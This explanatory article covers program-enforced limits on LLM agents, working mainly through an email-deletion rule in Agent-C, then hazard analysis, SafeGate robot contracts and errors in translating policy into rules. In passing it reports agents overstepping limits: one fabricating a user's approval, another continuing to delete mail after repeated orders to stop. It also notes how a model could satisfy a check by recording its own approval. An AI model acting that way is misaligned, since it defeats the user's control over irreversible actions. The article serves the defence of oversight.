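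Shi, Zhang and colleagues didn't examine annotations, so their study doesn't show how often a tool's label and description are both wrong. The same author normally writes both, so a mistaken belief about the code could easily end up in both. A mail server's author who thinks that `delete_email` uses the trash folder may write "moves a message to the trash" and set `destructiveHint: false`. The description would then not warn the model that the deletion is permanent, and a host that trusted the label might not ask the user to confirm it. A developer can find this error by calling the tool on a test message and checking whether the message appears in the trash.

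## Rules that a program checks before the agent acts

A formal rule can express the mail agent's limit, which a single label such as `destructiveHint` can't. The rule refers to a call's arguments and to earlier calls, and the host checks it before the call runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks such rules.

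### Turning the sentence into a rule

Rewriting "Never delete an email without the user's approval" takes four steps:

1. **Name the actions.** Deleting an email becomes a call to `delete_email` with a message ID. Approval has to be a call too, so that it appears in the record. Agent-C adds a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records what the user approved.
2. **State the condition.** Every deletion needs an earlier approval for the same message.
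3. **Record the history.** The program keeps a trace, which lists each call with its arguments, its result and any relevant facts about the mailbox.
4. **Test each proposed call.** Before a call runs, the program adds it to the trace and checks the rule.

Kamath and colleagues wrote a rule for cancelling orders in an online shop. The mail limit can follow the same pattern:

```
before(
  delete_email(message_id=m1), True,
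  action_confirmed(action_name=an, action_id=m2),
  an == "delete_email" && m2 == m1
)
```

The first line names the restricted call, and `True` applies the restriction to every such call. The rest describes the call that must come earlier, with the same message ID. In logical notation, for every message *m* and every step *t*:

delete(*m*, *t*) ⇒ there is a step *t′* < *t* with approved(*m*, *t′*)

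In a short session, the rule would work like this:

| Step | Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `delete_email(4127)` | Rejected, because the trace has no approval |
| 2 | `action_confirmed("delete_email", 4127)` | Runs, after the user agrees |
| 3 | `delete_email(4127)` | Runs |
| 4 | `delete_email(4128)` | Rejected, because the approval was for 4127 |

The language has other predicates for other kinds of limit:

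| Predicate | What it requires | Possible mail rule |
|---|---|---|
| `Before` | An earlier call | Get approval before deleting |
| `After` | A later call | Log every deletion |
| `Forall` | A condition on every call to a tool | Send mail only to the user's manager |
| `Exists` | At least one call of a certain kind | Save a backup at some point |
| `Seq` | One call followed by another | Save a backup, then write a report |

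Exceptions are easy to get wrong. The full warning lets the agent discard drafts that it wrote in this session. A developer might try to encode this exception by joining two `Before` rules with "or", one requiring approval and the other requiring that the agent created the message. Each `Before` covers the whole session, so the combined rule requires either that every deletion was approved or that every deleted message was the agent's own draft. An agent that discarded its own draft and then tried to delete an approved email would be blocked. The developer can fix this by replacing `True` with a check that the message is not one of the agent's own drafts, so that the approval requirement applies only to other mail.

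### How the check runs

Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logic and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of conditions. The solver checks whether the session could still continue without breaking any rule. A later approval can't satisfy a rule that requires approval before a deletion, so Agent-C rejects an unapproved deletion. An `After` rule that requires a log entry can still be satisfied later, so Agent-C allows the deletion. If the agent then stops without logging it, the session ends with an error, because Agent-C can't force the model to take a required action.

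After a rejection, Agent-C has the model try again. With open-weight models, it can back up to the start of the tool's name and generate from there, but with closed models it has to request the whole call again. If the attempts run out, the model receives an error message with possible reasons.

Agent-C's extra work raised the average time for ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model.

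### Compliance and completed tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The prompt-only agents had the policy in their instructions but no program to enforce it. With Agent-C, every model complied in 100 percent of tasks. A task counted as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy:

| Model and setting | Complied, prompt only | Completed, prompt only | Completed, Agent-C |
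|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Enforcement more than doubled Qwen's completion rate. The two stronger models' rates rose by at most 4.8 points, and some of these gains could be due to chance. Even no change would be a good result, since people often worry that strict checks will stop agents from finishing their work.

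The difference was larger when simulated customers tried to get the agent to break the policy. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 23.5 percent of the 17 retail cases and carried out the harmful request in 29.4 percent. With Agent-C, it did not carry out any of the harmful requests.

Formal rules alone were not enough. AgentSpec, another system that checks written rules, reached 84.1 percent compliance with Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, reached 77.1 percent and completed only 9.6 percent of the tasks.

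### What the program takes on trust

Agent-C's compliance score is perfect largely because it is designed never to run a call that would break one of its rules. The score is weak evidence that those rules fully capture the written policy.

The approval record is the weakest part of the mail rule. In Agent-C, the model itself calls `action_confirmed`, so the rule checks that the model recorded an approval, not that the user gave one. An agent that made up an approval, as one did in the mailbox experiment, could record it and satisfy the rule. The host should write the record when the user clicks a button, and the model should have no way to create it.

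A user may also change their mind after approving a deletion. `Before` requires only one earlier approval, so the rule still permits the deletion after the user says "Actually, keep that one." The developer would have to also record withdrawals and forbid any deletion that follows one.

Agent-C also assumes that nothing else changes the data while it works. This may not be true of a mailbox, because the user can edit one of the agent's drafts on a phone after the program has checked who wrote it.

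### Starting from what could go wrong

The sentence about deletion suggests a rule for `delete_email`, but the agent may have other ways to delete mail. A hazard analysis can help find them because it starts from the harm and works back to the actions that could cause it.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk fields. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and emails the people affected. The developer lists those people, what each of them values and how they could lose it. The user, for example, values privacy and could lose it if the agent moved a work meeting and told a colleague that the reason was a medical appointment. This leads to a requirement to keep private details out of notifications, and then to a checkable rule that no `send_email`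 call may contain private data that its recipient should not see.

For the mail agent, the loss is a message that the user needed and can't recover. Working back from that loss, the developer might find that it could be caused by `delete_email`, emptying the trash, filters that delete future mail, or terminal commands. Each of these needs a rule, or the agent shouldn't have access to it.

To check rules about private data, the program has to know which data is private. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools carry required labels, where MCP has only optional hints. The labels cover three things:

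- **Capability:** whether the tool can read, write or execute.
- **Confidentiality:** whether the data is sensitive.
- **Trust:** whether a tool's output is verified.

If the labels are correct, a rule can block private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, including tools added after the developer wrote the rule. Other rules can require an action, send it to the user for confirmation, or allow it without confirmation, so the user gets fewer requests to approve.

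Doshi and colleagues tested this only on a formal model of the calendar agent. They used Alloy, a program that explores every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak without the policies, but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. The test did not involve a language model, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would intercept real tool calls. The result shows that the rules are consistent with the safety goal in a small model, but the test did not measure how well developers would find the hazards or label real data.

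### Safety contracts for robots

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) starts from ISO 12100, an international machine safety standard that distinguishes a hazard, such as a hot cup, from a hazardous situation, in which the cup could burn someone, and from the burn itself. The paper's system, SafeGate, uses a language model to list the hazards in a command, with categories adapted mainly from a related standard for personal care robots. SafeGate then follows a fixed procedure to authorize the command, reject it or request more information.

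For each authorized command, the system compiles a contract from templates that people wrote. The same structure could work for email:

| Part of the contract | When it applies | Possible mail rule |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Before a particular action | The user has approved this deletion |
| Invariant | Throughout the task | The legal folder never loses a message |
| Abort condition | At any moment | Halt if the user writes "stop" |

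After an abort, the monitor rejects every further action the planner proposes. Summer Yue's agent kept running commands after several orders to stop, so a host with an abort condition outside the model might have saved some of the email.

Obi and colleagues tested the gate on 230 robot commands that they had compiled:

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
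| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP, checking constraints | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard, checking constraints | 74.7% | 39% |

The two constraint checkers missed many dangers that their constraints didn't describe. Obi and colleagues write that this approach "catches what the researcher or engineer thought to check for". SafeGate did better by having a model look for hazards first, but that means it again depends on the model's judgement. If the model misses a hazard, the contract won't contain a rule against it.

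SafeGate's score may also be inflated, because the same team wrote the hazard templates and the benchmark. When a command was ambiguous, the system asked for clarification only 28 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for GPT-4o alone. In 30 simulated scenarios it blocked every command, but all 30 were hazardous, so the test couldn't show whether it would also block safe ones. The contracts had only a qualitative test on a real robot, so there is little evidence yet of how reliably they prevent accidents.

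### What gets lost in translation

A formal rule doesn't correctly enforce a written policy if the two differ in meaning. Agent-C's retail policy allows a refund to the original payment method or "an existing gift card". The rule that Kamath and colleagues print omits "existing" and accepts any payment method with `gift_card` in its name, whether or not the card exists. The refund tool may still catch a nonexistent card.

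Language models can write the rules too, and they make similar mistakes. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the retail policy into rules. A small Qwen model reached 100 percent compliance and 42.1 percent completion with both Claude's rules and the human-written ones. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions of the rule for viewing a customer's profile as correct, but Claude's version omits the requirement that the profile belong to the customer who identified themselves. As printed, it would let an agent identify one customer and then open another's profile. The test used only ordinary requests, so it was unlikely to expose this gap.

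A broader test comes from Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. They gave models simple puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, and added a constraint of about 16 words on average. A model either planned the moves itself or described the puzzle in a formal language, from which a solver worked out the moves. These are the percentages of correct plans by Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the test, on 100 block puzzles:

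| Method | No constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Model plans directly | 98 | 59 |
| Model writes PDDL, a planning language | 97 | 60 |
| Model writes PDDL, then edits it to add the constraint | 97 | 74 |
| The same, with error messages to help fix the code | 97 | 76 |
| Model writes code for a general logic solver | 42 | 24 |

Writing a formal description didn't protect Gemini from the effect of the constraint. Adding the constraint as a separate edit helped some models but not all. This suggests that a developer should first describe the tools correctly and then translate one limit at a time.

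A constraint such as "Do not stack block1 on top of block2" can be mistranslated into code without anyone noticing. In the reference solution by Huang and colleagues, this constraint requires three changes: a new property for forbidden pairs, a statement that these two blocks are such a pair, and a check before every stacking move. If a model leaves out the check, the code still runs but the constraint has no effect. Once models could use error messages to fix invalid code, most of the remaining errors were errors of meaning.

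Huang and colleagues also tested Gemini on a version of the puzzles that used nonsense words for all the objects and actions. Without a constraint, its PDDL was correct for all 100 puzzles. Adding a constraint lowered its score to 31, compared with 60 when the names were readable. A developer who wants a model to translate limits should therefore use readable names such as `delete_email`, even though the finished rule works equally well with opaque ones.

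These scores probably underestimate how well a developer could translate the mail limit. The models had to describe an entire puzzle, but an Agent-C rule concerns a few known tools, and a person can review it before use. The developer should also test the rule on calls it should block. A test for the profile rule, for example, would identify one customer and then request another's profile.

### Words that need judgement

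Some limits contain terms that a program can't evaluate. To enforce "Never archive an urgent message", a developer could define urgent mail as anything from a list of senders, but a new client with a deadline tomorrow wouldn't be on the list. A language model could label each message as urgent or not, but then the rule is only as reliable as those labels. The airline policy in the Agent-C test has the same problem. A program can check whether a passenger bought insurance, but not whether they are too ill to fly.

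Other limits concern what the agent writes. The retail policy forbids the agent to give "subjective recommendations or comments", and a rule about the order of tool calls can't enforce that.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy a program can enforce. They examined the requirements in three sets of test tasks for specialized agents and found that a program could enforce 74 percent of them. Of these, 95 percent needed only simple checks, such as validating a call's arguments. Simple checks could therefore cover about 70 percent of all the requirements.

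That figure comes from unusually clear policies. In their review of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, 85 percent stated no requirements precise enough to verify. Some just said to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word. All the benchmarks with verifiable rules covered specialized agents, which have a limited set of tools. An agent that can run any terminal command has far more ways around a rule. Removing the terminal from a mail agent may therefore do more good than writing rules for it.

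### Dividing the limit between program and prose

The checkable part is still worth enforcing. When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents in the experiments by Hong and colleagues violated enforceable ones in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. Programmed checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. A developer can therefore have a program enforce what it can check and use prose for the rest. The mail warning could divide like this:

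| Part of the warning | Program | Prose for the model |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion without approval | Requires a matching approval | Tells the agent to ask first |
| Every way of deleting | Covers the tools that the rules name | Covers methods that the developer missed |
| Exception for the agent's own drafts | Looks up who created the draft | Explains that the exception exists |
| Deleted mail may be impossible to recover | Nothing to check | Gives the reason |
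| Keep urgent mail in the inbox | Protects mail from listed senders | Asks the agent to judge the rest |

Prose still helps with the part of a rule that the program enforces, because an agent that knows it needs approval can ask for it at once and avoid a series of rejected calls.

The rejection message can also contain a written warning. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents may complete more tasks because a blocked call gives them clear feedback and a chance to choose a safe alternative. A message such as "Error M07" would provide neither unless the model could find the legend. A fuller message, such as "Message 4128 not deleted: the user hasn't approved it. Ask the user, or leave it in the inbox", uses a few more tokens, but only when the agent has tried to break the rule.
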